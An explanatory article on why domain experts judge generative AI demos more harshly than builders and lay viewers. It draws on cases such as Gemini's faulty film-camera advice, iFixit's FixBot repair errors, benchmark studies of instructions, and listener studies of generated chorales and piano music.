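# Why domain experts and model builders judge generative AI demos differently

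## What is a model demo, and who judges it?

The companies and researchers who build generative AI models regularly publish examples of what the models can do. These examples often impress their makers and the general public, but specialists in the relevant field find errors in them. In May 2024, a Google keynote video showed its Gemini model advising a photographer with a stuck film camera to open the back. PetaPixel's *Google's New Gemini AI Confidently Gives Wrong Camera Advice* (2024) pointed out that this would have destroyed the pictures. Musicians, engineers and poets have raised similar objections to generated music, machine parts and verse. Some of these disputes concern errors that anyone could confirm, while in others the two sides are answering different questions about the same output.

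### Generative models, demos and benchmarks

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images, sound or other material after training on many existing examples. A language model, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, typically computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text, picks one, adds it to what it has written and repeats. The choice usually involves chance, so the same request can produce a good answer on one attempt and a poor one on the next. Developers train their models further to give answers that people rate highly or that pass an automatic check, and current models can also look things up and run code, but any particular output can still be wrong.

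A demo is an output or recorded session that a model's makers or users choose to show as evidence of what the model can do. The word is older than generative AI. In *On the Function, Design, Execution, and Care of Demos*, the computer scientist Newell (1975) used it for any interaction between a visitor, an experimental system and a scientist who explains it. The purposes Newell lists include to back up a claim about the system, to "strut" (convey the quality and style of the research group) and to entertain.

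Newell's visitor saw the demo in person and could perhaps ask for another try. Most people now see a demo as a finished video or a page of pictures. Eckel, Ernst and Schröter (2023), in *Tech*, point to the showcase pages of image generators such as DALL·E 2 and Imagen, whose pictures circulate online as proof of ability without any live presentation. Viewers see pictures that somebody has selected, or cherry-picked, and cannot tell how many attempts came before.

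A benchmark is a fixed set of many tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Every model gets the same tasks, and failures count toward the score. A benchmark can therefore measure how often a model succeeds, which a demo can't. A model that gives one good answer in a video could have a success rate of 90 percent or 2 percent.

Benchmarks also have limits. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes them as proxies in which a representative set of examples stands in for all the inputs nobody could test, and the proxy fails if the model saw the test items during training. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) argued that no dataset can measure general ability, because every dataset reflects somebody's choice of task and material. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) adds that systems with high scores often disappoint in use, for example when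 software helps students finish an exercise without helping them remember anything later.

Scoring is simple when a task has an answer key. But demos often show open-ended tasks, such as writing a poem, furnishing a bathroom or advising a company, which have many acceptable answers and no key, so somebody has to judge the result. *EuroExec* (2026) is a benchmark of 413 open-ended questions that experienced professionals wrote from cases they had worked on. It uses experts as judges and reports that the cost has kept such studies rare. The cheaper substitute is a model judge, a language model that scores the output of other models.

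The Remote Labor Index comes closer to ordinary paid work. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gathered 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them found through freelancing platforms, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and product design. An AI system received the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compared its work with the professional's. In October 2025 the best system matched or beat the professional on 2.5 percent of projects. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 464* that the best rate was about 16 percent by July 2026. Brand and Burnham (2026) observe in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained, and a professional's job is usually neither, so even a high score would have limited meaning.

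### Builders, domain experts and lay judges

Three kinds of people judge demos. A builder is a researcher or company employee who made the model or prepared the demo. A domain expert is someone with training and practice in the output's field, such as a composer, mechanical engineer, poet or repair technician. A lay judge rates an output without training in its field. Many studies use crowd workers, lay judges recruited and paid through an online platform.

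These are roles, and a person can change role from one demo to the next. A builder who trained as a composer judges generated music as a domain expert, but is probably a lay judge of circuit boards. People do not always notice the change. Nielsen, in *The “A” in “AI” Stands For Amnesia*, applies to AI what the novelist Michael Crichton called Gell-Mann amnesia, in which a reader spots the mistakes in a newspaper story about a familiar subject, then trusts the next story anyway.

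How much the judge's role matters can be measured. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, asked 28 writers, nearly all from graduate creative writing programmes, to imitate well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. Three language models from 2024 received the same instructions and sample passages. Judges then compared human and model passages in pairs, without knowing who or what had written each one. The writers were the expert judges, though they never judged their own work, and 131 crowd workers were the lay judges. The experts preferred the human passage in 82.7 percent of pairs, and the lay judges preferred it in 44.0 percent.

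The two groups differed in their reasons as well as their votes. Lay judges tended to praise a passage for flowing well or being clear and easy to follow. Experts wrote at greater length about the narrator's point of view, the characters' inner lives and particular images, and they quoted the lines they had in mind. But the experts came from the same group that had written the human passages, so some of their preference may be for the kind of writing they were taught.

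### Four questions about one output

People who argue over a demo tend to run together four questions:

1. Was this made by a machine?
2. Do I like it?
3. Is it correct?
4. Would I accept it as finished work?

Suppose the owner of a wool shop finds a model-generated knitting pattern for a toddler's jumper. She assumes a person designed it, and she likes it very much. Then she checks the numbers. The pattern tells the knitter to cast on 90 stitches and immediately repeat an eight-stitch motif all the way round, which cannot work because 90 is not a multiple of eight. She could fix that in a minute, but she still would not sell the pattern, because the neck opening is too tight to go over a toddler's head. She can consistently believe that a person designed the pattern, like it, find it incorrect and decide not to sell it.

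For real judges, too, these are separate questions. When Chakrabarty and Dhillon later told writers which texts had come from a model, one writer who had preferred a generated passage reported feeling "pretty horrified", having expected to be able to tell. The preference was sincere, but the writer had been wrong about the passage's origin. Finding that people can't identify generated work therefore doesn't show whether it is good, and finding that they enjoy it doesn't show whether it is correct.

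The difference between liking a demo and accepting its output is greatest when the viewer has no use for the output. *The Dancing Bear Problem*, a post on the blog Elegant Hack, compares many AI demos to a circus bear whose audience cheers because it can dance at all. Its author was delighted when a model first produced legible scenes for a novel, but later needed scenes good enough to keep and took over the writing.

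Mazeika and colleagues built this distinction into their scoring. Their evaluators first decide whether a reasonable client would accept the work as what they commissioned, then whether it is better than the professional's. They report that evaluators agreed 94.4 percent of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds because almost everything failed, and two evaluators who each passed 2.5 percent of projects at random would agree about 95 percent of the time. The researchers expect agreement to fall as the work grows more complex.

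A single score for overall quality can be very unreliable. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), experts rated AI-written analyses for a lung cancer research task, and the statistic measuring their agreement on overall quality was negative. Roughly, knowing which output an expert was rating didn't help predict the score. The study had few raters, and its rating form may have been at fault. One remedy its authors suggest is to score factual correctness, choice of method and biological plausibility separately. Two experts can agree about every feature of a plan and still give it very different overall scores if one cares most about method and the other cares most about biology.

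### Four kinds of fault

A judge's objection to an output is usually one of four kinds, which differ in how far a procedure can settle them.

False statements are the easiest errors to check. If the knitting pattern warns that superwash wool will shrink into felt in the washing machine, anyone can look up the term and learn that manufacturers treat this wool to prevent that, but they have to think to look. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that polish still encourages people to assume answers are correct. It also reports that a reporter who covers AI lost a job after publishing quotations that a model had invented, though comparing a quotation with its source takes no special training.

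A broken rule of the craft is a departure from the rules practitioners work by, such as the rule that the stitch count must fit the motif. A program can often check a rule that is explicit. But practitioners also break rules on purpose, which is not a fault. One lay judge in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study complained that the sentences in a passage were "so unbearably long", but the passage was an imitation of David Foster Wallace, a novelist known for very long sentences. A program that counted words per sentence would have made the same mistake.

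Work can follow every instruction and still fail to serve its purpose, like a jumper knitted exactly to the pattern with a neck too tight for the child's head. Trying the work out often reveals this kind of fault, and sometimes a simple measurement is enough. One system in the Remote Labor Index delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Other cases need a person who knows what the client will do with the work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a bathroom design for which the model GPT-5.5 supplied a handsome picture made with an image generator. The 3D model that was supposed to lie behind the picture was crude and malformed. Anyone who opened the file could see this, but a person who only wanted to admire the bathroom would have had no reason to open it. A longer checklist does not fully solve the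 problem. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed scoring lists for each project and found that work could satisfy the items and still fall short of professional standards.

Weak taste covers the faults that remain when the work is true, well made and usable, such as a dull motif, a stale metaphor, or a paragraph that explains what the dialogue has already made plain. No procedure settles whether these are faults, but that doesn't make verdicts on taste arbitrary. In Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study, agreement on writing quality ranged from 0.41 to 0.67 among experts and from 0.07 to 0.22 among lay judges, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) argues from earlier research that the remaining disagreement among experts is part of creative evaluation and should not be treated as measurement error.

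Experts do not always agree more readily on correctness than on taste. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 AI-generated research ideas on six dimensions, including novelty and importance, and found it hardest to agree on soundness. This may be because they only read the ideas. Checking whether an idea is sound requires doing the research, so the experts could only predict whether it would hold up.

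### A tendency with exceptions

Experts tend to be harder on demos than builders and lay judges are, but this needs testing case by case. The best-known examples are a poor sample because they became known by going wrong. In *GPT 5 overdue overhyped and underwhelming*, Marcus recounts how commenters on the forum Hacker News picked apart a demonstration of the Bernoulli effect, a principle of fluid flow, within hours of the GPT-5 launch in August 2025. Marcus is a persistent critic of the industry and had reason to pass the story on. A demo in which specialists found nothing to correct would hardly have made a story, so critics select their examples too.

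Controlled comparisons avoid this problem, but their results differ. Chakrabarty and Dhillon repeated their test after fine-tuning one of the models (training it further) on the complete works of each author it was to imitate. This time experts preferred the generated passage in 62 percent of pairs and lay judges in 69 percent, and the difference between the two groups was no longer statistically significant.

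Experts can even seem more generous than builders when the two groups apply different standards. Sakana AI submitted three papers written by its AI Scientist system to a workshop at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. According to the company's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication*, reviewers gave one of the papers an average score of 6.33, above the usual threshold for acceptance. Sakana AI itself judged that none of the three met its internal standard for the main conference, as The Decoder's *AI generated paper passes peer review before planned withdrawal* reported. Workshops of this kind accept 60 to 70 percent of submissions, while main conferences accept 20 to 30 percent. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), writing about the system in *Nature*, say that the workshop had a lower bar, so the reviewers may have thought no better of the paper than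 the system's builders did.

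## What can go wrong when a model explains how to use a device?

Instructions can be wrong even when every step is sensible at some point in the job. In the Google keynote video, for example, Gemini suggested opening the back of a film camera. Photographers do this every time they finish a roll, but they have to rewind the film first.

### The stuck film camera

Google showed the clip on 14 May 2024 at I/O, its annual developer conference, in a promotional video about the future of its search engine. According to The Verge's *Google's Gemini video search makes factual error in demo* (2024), the clip advertised a feature that lets people film something and ask a question about it aloud. The user filmed a camera with a stuck lever and asked "why is the lever not moving all the way". Gemini listed possible fixes, and the video highlighted one: "open the back door and gently remove the film."

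A roll of 35 mm film comes in a light-proof cassette. In a typical manual camera, the photographer puts the cassette in one side and attaches the loose end of the film to a spool on the other. Each stroke of the advance lever pulls one picture's width of fresh film out of the cassette and winds the previous picture onto the spool. The same stroke usually readies the shutter.

The far end of the film is fixed inside the cassette, so after the last picture no more film can come out and the lever stops partway. PetaPixel thought this was the most likely explanation for what the video showed, since it happens with every roll. A jam or a broken part could also stop the lever, and nobody can tell for certain from the clip which one it was.

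Film stays sensitive to light until somebody develops it. By the end of a roll, nearly all the pictures are on the spool, outside the cassette, and only the closed back of the camera keeps them dark. If the back opens in daylight, the light ruins the images, although a few pictures deep in the coil may survive because the outer layers shield them. The photographer in the demo was outdoors or in a lit room.

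The correct order for a finished roll is:

1. Press the rewind release button, usually on the base of the camera, so that the film can run backwards.
2. Turn the rewind crank until it suddenly moves freely, which means the film has left the spool.
3. Open the back and take out the cassette.

If the film has jammed and won't rewind, the photographer may have to open the back, but only in complete darkness, such as inside a light-proof bag. Gemini's suggestion would have been usable if it had included that condition.

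Of the other suggestions on the screen, firing the camera is a reasonable test, because many cameras lock the lever after winding until the photographer takes a picture, and the test wastes one frame at most. Cleaning the battery contacts with alcohol might revive an electronic shutter but won't help if the film has run out. Working the lever again gently is harmless, but forcing it can tear the film at the end of a roll. Pressing the rewind button came closest to the right answer, but it only frees the film, and the photographer still has to turn the crank. Gemini also suggested nudging the shutter to reset it, which PetaPixel considered an easy way to damage a camera.

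Nilay Patel, The Verge's editor-in-chief, published the criticism on the day of the keynote, and PetaPixel credited The Verge in its own report. Neither article includes a response from Google. Patel is a technology journalist, not a camera technician, but anyone who had used a film camera regularly could have spotted the problem.

To everyone else the answer looked good, and much of it was. Gemini had identified the object in a video and connected the spoken question to the right part of it, which was probably what the demo was meant to show. The list also read like a troubleshooting page in a manual, with short commands that each gave one action. Even the word "gently" suggested care, but handling the film gently only keeps it from tearing, and the danger was exposure to light.

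### Why instructions are hard to judge by reading

Whether a repair step is correct depends on what the person has already done and what state the device is in, and the text may mention neither. A later test of a specialised repair chatbot produced several examples.

In December 2025 iFixit, a company that publishes free repair guides and sells tools and parts, released a chatbot called FixBot. In its announcement, *Introducing FixBot*, iFixit promised that the chatbot reasons "the way a master technician would". FixBot searches the company's 125,000 repair guides, its question forum and a large collection of manuals before it answers, and iFixit tests it on thousands of real repair questions. iFixit also warned in the announcement that FixBot sometimes gets things wrong.

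In *I couldn't fix it with iFixit's AI FixBot*, Hollister described trying FixBot on three devices for The Verge. One was an old Sony monitor with a cathode-ray tube, the bulky glass screen used in televisions before flat panels. These tubes can hold a lethal electric charge even when unplugged. FixBot told Hollister to "discharge the anode before opening the case". Nobody can follow the steps in that order because the anode, the tube's high-voltage connection, is inside the case, though the instruction looks like responsible safety advice.

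A missing warning is even harder to spot, because the reader has to know it should be there. Hollister also opened a Nintendo 64 games console with FixBot's spoken help. iFixit's written guide includes an instruction to remove the two front feet before turning the console over. FixBot left that out, and the feet fell off. This did no damage, but somebody reading a transcript would have had no reason to expect the feet to fall off.

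Instructions also leave out checks that their intended readers would already have made. The monitor's real fault was a broken power cord, which FixBot did not ask about until Hollister mentioned it. FixBot recommended removing the main circuit board and resoldering the power circuit. iFixit's chief executive, Kyle Wiens, suggested that the underlying model had probably followed a factory service manual written for technicians, who would have ruled out the cord before opening it. That could explain why FixBot went straight to disassembly, but not why it chose a board that does not contain the power circuit.

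A model can recommend a step that can't be undone. FixBot gave Hollister instructions to push a discharge tool under the rubber cap that covers the anode. Andy King, who founded the website CRT Database, told Hollister that the caps on this type of monitor are glued down and break easily. King advised unplugging the monitor and leaving it for a long time so that the charge drains by itself. FixBot gave similar advice in a second conversation, after iFixit had added the monitor's service manual to its library. It then analyzed a photograph of the circuit board and reported signs of a cracked solder joint, but King looked at the joints and found nothing wrong with them.

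iFixit employs people who know a great deal about repair, so this was not a case of software engineers straying into an unfamiliar trade. But Wiens told Hollister that the company does not write service manuals for cathode-ray tubes, and on this device King was the expert. Wiens also said that FixBot had helped with 15,000 successful repairs during its trial period. Hollister's three devices can't show whether that record is good or bad, because they give no error rate. They do show that searching a library of tested guides does not remove every error. When the reassembled console would not close, FixBot needed several attempts to find the cause, a misaligned power button. Google's Gemini, a general chatbot, suggested it the first time Hollister asked.

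### What technical writers check

Professional writers of instructions have an international standard, IEC/IEEE 82079-1, which covers products ranging from a can of paint to an industrial plant. CENELEC's *Preparation of information for use (instructions for use) of products* (2019), the European draft of the 2019 edition, treats instructions as part of the product and notes that defective ones can expose a supplier to liability claims.

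The standard lists qualities that instructions should have, including correctness, completeness, consistency and minimalism. Completeness and minimalism conflict, since every extra warning makes the page longer and the other warnings easier to skip. A separate part covers safety information, including how to word warnings and where to put them on the page. The standard also covers troubleshooting and repair by both skilled and non-skilled people, and has writers consider who will do the work. That difference in skill matters a great deal when a chatbot turns a technician's manual into advice for an amateur.

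Its guidance on evaluation separates a desk check, in which a reviewer inspects the text, from an empirical check of whether the instructions work in use. The 2019 edition put empirical methods into the normative part, which contains the requirements. A desk check by a photographer would have caught the camera error. Other faults show up sooner when someone follows the steps on the real device. For example, a person who tries to discharge an anode through a closed case discovers the mistake immediately.

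### Error rates in generated instructions

*DoGBench* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could write software documentation that experienced technical writers would accept. Each of the 292 tasks began with a real change to an open-source program or a reported gap in its documentation. The agent had to edit the documentation, or leave it alone if nothing needed changing. A model judge then scored each edit against a checklist written for that task. A sample of these checklists covered about 91 percent of the requirements of people who maintain the programs.

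Seven agents took the main test of 117 tasks. The best scored 47.3 out of 100, where 100 means meeting every requirement of every task. The test has no human score for comparison, so this result doesn't show how the agent compares with a technical writer. The agents also had one attempt and no internet access. Two of the researchers work for a company that builds documentation agents.

The kinds of fault are more informative than the score. In an audit of 1,267 edits, only 6.1 percent contained invented material, such as a setting that does not exist. But 36.6 percent misdescribed something real, 45.5 percent left out something readers needed to finish their task, and 21.0 percent omitted a prerequisite such as a permission or a required version. A reviewer who looked only for made-up features would have missed most of these faults. For example, an edit about Helm, a tool for installing software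 on groups of servers, opened by stating that a new default applied to both installations and upgrades. But software first installed with the previous version keeps the old behaviour unless the user changes it.

Repair advice has similar problems. For *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions*, Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2026) collected 991 questions that people had posted on Reddit about phones, computers and lost data. Three specialists, each with more than ten years of experience, wrote reference answers. Three others checked the answers and revised 31 of them. Six language models then answered the same questions, and a language model scored their answers.

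Phone repair was the weakest area. For three of the six models, including Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, the judge rated fewer than a quarter of the phone answers as safe. The low ratings are partly due to the test. The researchers asked the models for one concise paragraph without bullet points, which leaves little room for warnings, and missing warnings were a common reason for a low safety score. The judge was also a smaller model from the same family as GPT-5.4, the top-scoring model, and may have rated answers in a familiar style more highly.

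All six models scored higher for completeness than for correctness on questions about phones that would not start properly, the largest group of phone questions. GPT-5.4's answers in English averaged 4.4 out of 5 for completeness and 3.3 for correctness. The judge saw the technician's answer only when scoring correctness. The gap is consistent with repair advice looking more thorough to a judge who doesn't know the right answer, though it could have other explanations because the two scores measure different things.

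Rahman and colleagues also read some of the low-scoring answers. For failing hard drives, GPT-5.4 sometimes recommended running a disk repair program before copying the drive. Such programs can write to the drive and destroy files that a copy would have saved. As with the camera, both steps are part of the job, but doing them in the wrong order can cause a permanent loss.

A developer can prevent some ordering errors by computing the sequence of steps separately from the text. *Automated Assembly Instruction Generation from CAD Models Using Grounded Large Language Models* (D'Souza, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that does this for assembly manuals. It starts from an engineering file that describes a product's parts and stores rules of the form "part A goes before part B". An ordinary algorithm builds the sequence by repeatedly picking a part whose predecessors are already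 in it. If several parts qualify, the program flags the choice for a human reviewer. The language model writes one sentence for each step, using only the recorded names, quantities and tightening values. Nobody can export the manual until a person has resolved every flag.

The researchers demonstrated the system on one built-in example with six parts, which shows that it runs but not how often it is right. The system does not check whether a part can physically reach its place. It also depends on someone having recorded the necessary rules. For example, without a rule to rewind the film before opening a film camera, it could still put those steps in the wrong order.

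Studies of furniture and household products show that results depend heavily on what the researchers check. *AssemblyLens* (2026) describes a system that turns furniture manuals into text instructions for blind and low-vision people. The researchers compared the instructions with the original manuals, and 31 of 34 met their criteria, although people had already corrected the output of the system's earlier stages. One of the three failures contained a false claim that the manual prohibited power drills. Another left out the need to tighten the locking nuts from both sides. The ban on drills seems sensible, and a reader would have to check the manual to discover that it was false.

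In *Lost in Instructions* (2026), Padma Reddy, Balasubramanian and colleagues watched blind participants use AI-rewritten instructions on real products. None of them completed a task independently, and they got fewer than half of the steps right. In one example, ChatGPT wrongly described a part as a metal mesh. The result does not contradict the 31 out of 34, because the systems were different and agreement with a manual is a different test from finishing the job. It also overstates the difficulty for sighted people, because many of the manuals rely on diagrams and the AI tools often kept references to visual details that blind users could not use.

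AI-generated instructions are sometimes rated higher than human-verified ones. For *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026), one of the researchers reviewed 20 pairs of software tutorials, each pairing a human-verified tutorial from the internet with an AI-generated one for the same task. The reviewer judged 18 of the generated tutorials fully correct, against 15 of the online ones, and preferred the generated version in 17 pairs. One reason is that the generated tutorials were written for the exact task, while some of the online ones left readers to adapt general advice. But the reviewer was not independent, and judged the tutorials by reading them alongside a screenshot. The two faulty AI tutorials each lacked a required step, a fault that is easy to miss without trying the instructions.

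Models can also be better than people at choosing a repair, at least when the people are not specialists. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), nine people and 29 language models answered the same 40 questions about which maintenance action suits a fault in industrial equipment. The people averaged 45.0 percent, and the best scored 67.5 percent. Seven models scored higher than that, up to 80.0 percent, but with only 40 questions, none of their leads over the best person was statistically significant. Participants did not need a certificate in diagnosing heating and cooling equipment, so certified technicians might have scored higher.

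None of these studies had a model's builders and repair technicians rate the same instructions. In *Intelligent Manufacturing Support* (2025), three staff members who work with the machines at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States rated six generated answers about using equipment, troubleshooting and safety. That is too small a sample to establish an error rate, and the study had no builders for comparison. For device instructions, the claim that builders are easier to please than technicians therefore rests on individual cases such as the Sony monitor.

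## What do musicians hear in generated music that other listeners miss?

Bad music rarely has practical consequences for the listener, so someone who enjoys a generated song has little reason to search it for faults. The faults a musician can find depend on what the model produced. Some models write a score, which tells performers what notes to play and when. Others produce a finished recording with instruments and often a singing voice. A musician can check a score note by note without hearing it, but has to pick out the notes in a recording by ear, where they are mixed with the performance and the sound.

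Many score models write MIDI files instead of printed notation. A MIDI file lists each note's pitch, starting time, length and loudness, and a synthesizer turns the list into sound.

### A chorale with parallel fifths

Harmony students often start with the four-part chorale, a hymn-like piece in which soprano, alto, tenor and bass mostly change notes together. According to Music Theory Practice's *The Infinite Chorale*, a web page that plays an endless computer-written chorale, Bach taught harmony this way and theory classes still do. Students learn, among other rules, to avoid parallel fifths.

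A perfect fifth is a distance of seven semitones (steps between neighbouring piano keys, black keys included), such as from C up to G or from D up to A. If the bass moves from C to D while the tenor moves from G to A, the two voices rise by the same amount and stay a fifth apart, which musicians call parallel fifths. The table shows them inside a full four-part chord change, with one way of avoiding them.

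| Voice | First chord | Second chord, with parallel fifths | Second chord, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soprano | C | D (up) | A (down) |
| Alto | E | F (up) | D (down) |
| Tenor | G | A (up) | F (down) |
| Bass | C | D (up) | D (up) |

Both versions contain the same two chords, C major and D minor, and every note belongs to its chord. The fault is in how the voices move between the chords. In the faulty version, all four voices rise by one step, which also puts the soprano and bass in parallel octaves, another thing students learn to avoid. In the corrected version, the upper three voices fall while the bass rises.

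The rule exists because the two notes of a fifth blend easily. A sung note contains fainter, higher frequencies at whole multiples of its main frequency. The upper note of a fifth vibrates about three times for every two vibrations of the lower one, so many of these higher frequencies coincide. For example, a bass C at about 131 hertz and a tenor G at about 196 hertz both contain a frequency near 392 hertz. *The Bach Generator That Stopped Repairing*, an account of a chorale-writing program, explains that two voices that keep landing on such intervals in parallel stop sounding like two voices, which is a loss in a style that depends on four independent melodies.

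A trained reader can find the fault in the score without hearing the music. Four voices form six pairs, and the reader compares each pair at every chord change. A 16-bar chorale with four chords to the bar has 63 changes, so a complete check takes 378 comparisons, but an experienced teacher looks first at suspicious places, such as a change in which all the voices move in the same direction.

A casual listener hears two pleasant chords. To notice the parallel fifths, the listener would have to follow the tenor and the bass separately, which is especially hard on a piano because all four voices have the same tone. The listener has also heard plenty of parallel fifths in other music. Rock guitarists produce them on purpose when they slide a power chord, which is built on a fifth, along the neck. They are a fault in the chorale only because it was supposed to be in Bach's style.

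A program can avoid parallel fifths without a generative model, but a chorale that follows every rule can still be dull. Music Theory Practice promises "no parallel fifths, ever" from its program, which chooses each chord with a grammar of harmony and places the voices with a separate component.

### The Bach Doodle, Irish jigs and written theory

On 21 March 2019 Google put an interactive chorale generator, the Bach Doodle, on its home page. Visitors entered a two-bar melody, and a model trained on 306 of Bach's chorales added the other three voices. The model filled in the missing notes, then repeatedly erased some and filled them in again. Visitors did not need to know harmony to use it, so most could judge the result only by whether it sounded nice.

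Some people heard more than that. In *I'll be Bach* (2019), a MetaFilter discussion from the same day, one commenter had entered "Ein feste Burg", a Lutheran hymn that Bach harmonized, and thought the result sounded like Paul Hindemith, a composer born 145 years after Bach died. The commenter also liked what the Doodle did with the minor-key version of "Frère Jacques" from Mahler's First Symphony.

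Only someone who knew both composers' music could have made the Hindemith remark, although it is one person's impression of one attempt and doesn't identify a wrong note. A listener who didn't know how Bach's harmony differs from Hindemith's might just have found the chords interesting.

An expert in chorales isn't necessarily an expert in other music. Bob Sturm of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm invited researchers to build systems that generate Irish double jigs for the AI Music Generation Challenge, first held in 2020. Practitioners of Irish traditional music judged the tunes.

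A double jig is a dance tune with six quick notes to the bar, usually in two eight-bar parts that players repeat. Musicians normally play it as a single melody, so the rule about parallel fifths doesn't apply. A practitioner can ask other questions, such as whether the tune is comfortable to play on a fiddle or flute, whether dancers can feel the beat, and whether it copies a tune people already play. A classically trained composer who has never played at an Irish session could easily miss these problems, and would be closer to a lay judge of jigs.

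Language models have become much better at written music theory. *Testing LLMs on Undergraduate Music Theory*, which tests knowledge and not composition, gave each model 12 questions in a single prompt, asking for the notes of unusually awkward chords. Among models from 2025, GPT 4.1 scored 16 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0. Their successors GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 83 and 91 percent, and GPT 5.6 Sol got everything right. The author had expected the free models to score between 30 and 50 percent. Not every newer model improved, since Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lower than 2.5 Pro.

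The hardest question in that test had an answer that nobody could check by ear. The correct notes of the chord were B sharp, D double sharp, F triple sharp and A sharp, which are the same piano keys as C, E, G sharp and B flat. A model that gave the simpler names would be wrong, because the spelling shows how the chord relates to the key of the piece, but its answer would sound the same when played. Only a third of the models spelled the chord correctly. One commenter, a self-described amateur musician who was once "pretty good at theory", also got it wrong.

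### What listeners can and can't identify

Spelling a chord on paper is a different skill from recognizing it in a recording, for models as well as for people. In *LLMs can read music, but struggle to hear it*, Carone, Roman and Ripollés (2026) tested two versions of Gemini 2.5 and Qwen2.5-Omni on three basic musical skills. They argue that most evaluations of musical understanding mix up listening with reading a score. A model that does well on written theory may therefore be a poor judge of audio. Newer models may hear better than the three tested.

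The most widely quoted figure for human listeners comes from a 2025 survey by the polling company Ipsos for the streaming service Deezer. About 9,000 people listened to three tracks and tried to tell which were entirely AI-generated, and 97 percent failed to identify all three correctly.

That rule makes the figure hard to interpret. Someone who tossed a coin for each track would get all three right one time in eight, and so would fail 87.5 percent of the time. The participants did worse than that, perhaps because one track misled most of them. A "don't know" option would also raise the failure rate, because someone who picked at random from three answers for each track would fail about 96 percent of the time. Even a listener who is right about 80 percent of tracks would fail about half the time, because 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is 0.51.

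In the survey, 97 percent is the share of people who made at least one mistake in sorting three tracks, not the share of tracks they got wrong. The figure covers the general public, so musicians may have done better, though trained musicians have failed similar tests. It also measures only whether people could tell that a machine made the music, not whether the music was good. Deezer develops software that detects generated music, so it had a commercial interest in finding that people can't detect it themselves.

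### Musical training and lower ratings

*TASTE* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026), a smaller study, asked listeners about quality and recorded how much training each had. It introduced two models that generate piano music from a written description. AR writes the piece in order from beginning to end, while DiT starts from random noise and refines all parts of the piece together. The study compared them with two earlier systems, text2midi and MIDI-LLM, and with a set of reference pieces.

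Twenty-two people each rated 15 excerpts, up to 30 seconds long, from 1 to 5 without knowing where they came from. The researchers used each system's first output for each description rather than choosing the best. They played everything through the same synthesizer, so the ratings reflect the notes and their timing, not recording quality.

Yao and colleagues transcribed the reference pieces from publicly available AI-generated piano music rather than human performances. Their study can therefore show how musical training affects opinions of generated music, but not whether musicians prefer music by people.

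| Source of the excerpt | Average rating, under two years of training (10 people) | Average rating, two years or more (12 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference pieces | 4.00 | 3.72 |
| TASTE (AR) | 3.37 | 3.17 |
| TASTE (DiT) | 2.97 | 2.53 |
| MIDI-LLM | 2.93 | 2.72 |
| text2midi | 2.90 | 2.56 |

The group with more training rated every source lower on average. Across all 22 people, the rank correlation between training and average rating was −0.48. A rank correlation of −1 would mean that ratings always fell as training rose, and 0 would mean no consistent relationship. The estimate is very uncertain because the group is so small, with a 95 percent interval from about −0.07 to −0.75. The study also provides little evidence about composers or concert pianists, since two years of piano lessons don't make someone a domain expert.

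Trained listeners may give lower ratings because they hear faults that others miss, or because they hear the same things but expect more from a piece before giving it a 4. Ratings alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Written reasons would help, like those the writers gave in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study when they quoted particular lines.

A stricter standard alone should lower all the ratings by a similar amount. The gap between the groups was about 0.2 points for AR and 0.44 for DiT, which the less trained group placed third and the more trained group placed last. Training may have helped people notice something wrong with DiT's music. But each group gave each system only 30 or 36 ratings, so a difference of this size could easily be chance. Both groups ranked the reference pieces first and AR second.

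Musical training made no difference to another task. After rating an excerpt, listeners read two descriptions of a scene or mood and chose the one that suited the music. Both groups chose the intended description for about 78 percent of the excerpts from Yao and colleagues' two models and about 70 percent of the reference pieces, where guessing would give 50 percent. Listeners apparently don't need music lessons to judge whether a piece suits a scene such as a gathering storm, at least when the alternative is a different scene.

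### Structure, phrasing, harmony and voices

A piece of generated music can sound convincing at every moment but lack long-range structure. Musicians often listen for this weakness, but thirty seconds is too short to reveal it. In many pieces, an opening section gives way to a contrasting one and then returns, perhaps with changes. A listener has to remember the opening to recognize its return, and a model has to keep track of it to write that return.

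Yao and colleagues tested structure with software. Their models worked from a plan that divided the piece into lettered sections, such as A, B and A again, with a length for each. The software looked for section changes in the finished music and counted those within five seconds of a planned change. The score, from 0 to 1, falls when planned changes are missing or unplanned ones appear. DiT scored 0.87 and AR scored 0.52, although listeners had preferred AR. The listeners heard only the openings, so they had little chance to notice whether either model kept to its plan. The comparison of scores isn't quite fair, because DiT received the plan of a reference piece while AR had to write its own.

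The researchers, who were model builders, trained a version of AR without the largest of their three sets of labelled music. The automatic quality scores hardly changed, but when the researchers themselves listened to a few samples, the music sounded structurally simpler and worse to them.

Phrasing is how a performer groups notes, for example by slowing slightly at the end of a line, leaving a small gap or playing one note more softly than the next. It can be wrong even when every pitch is right. In Yao and colleagues' tests, each description asked for one of four playing styles, which combined steady or flexible timing with connected or detached notes. An automatic classifier recognized the requested style in 27 percent of AR's pieces and 35 percent of DiT's. Random guessing among four equally common styles would be right 25 percent of the time.

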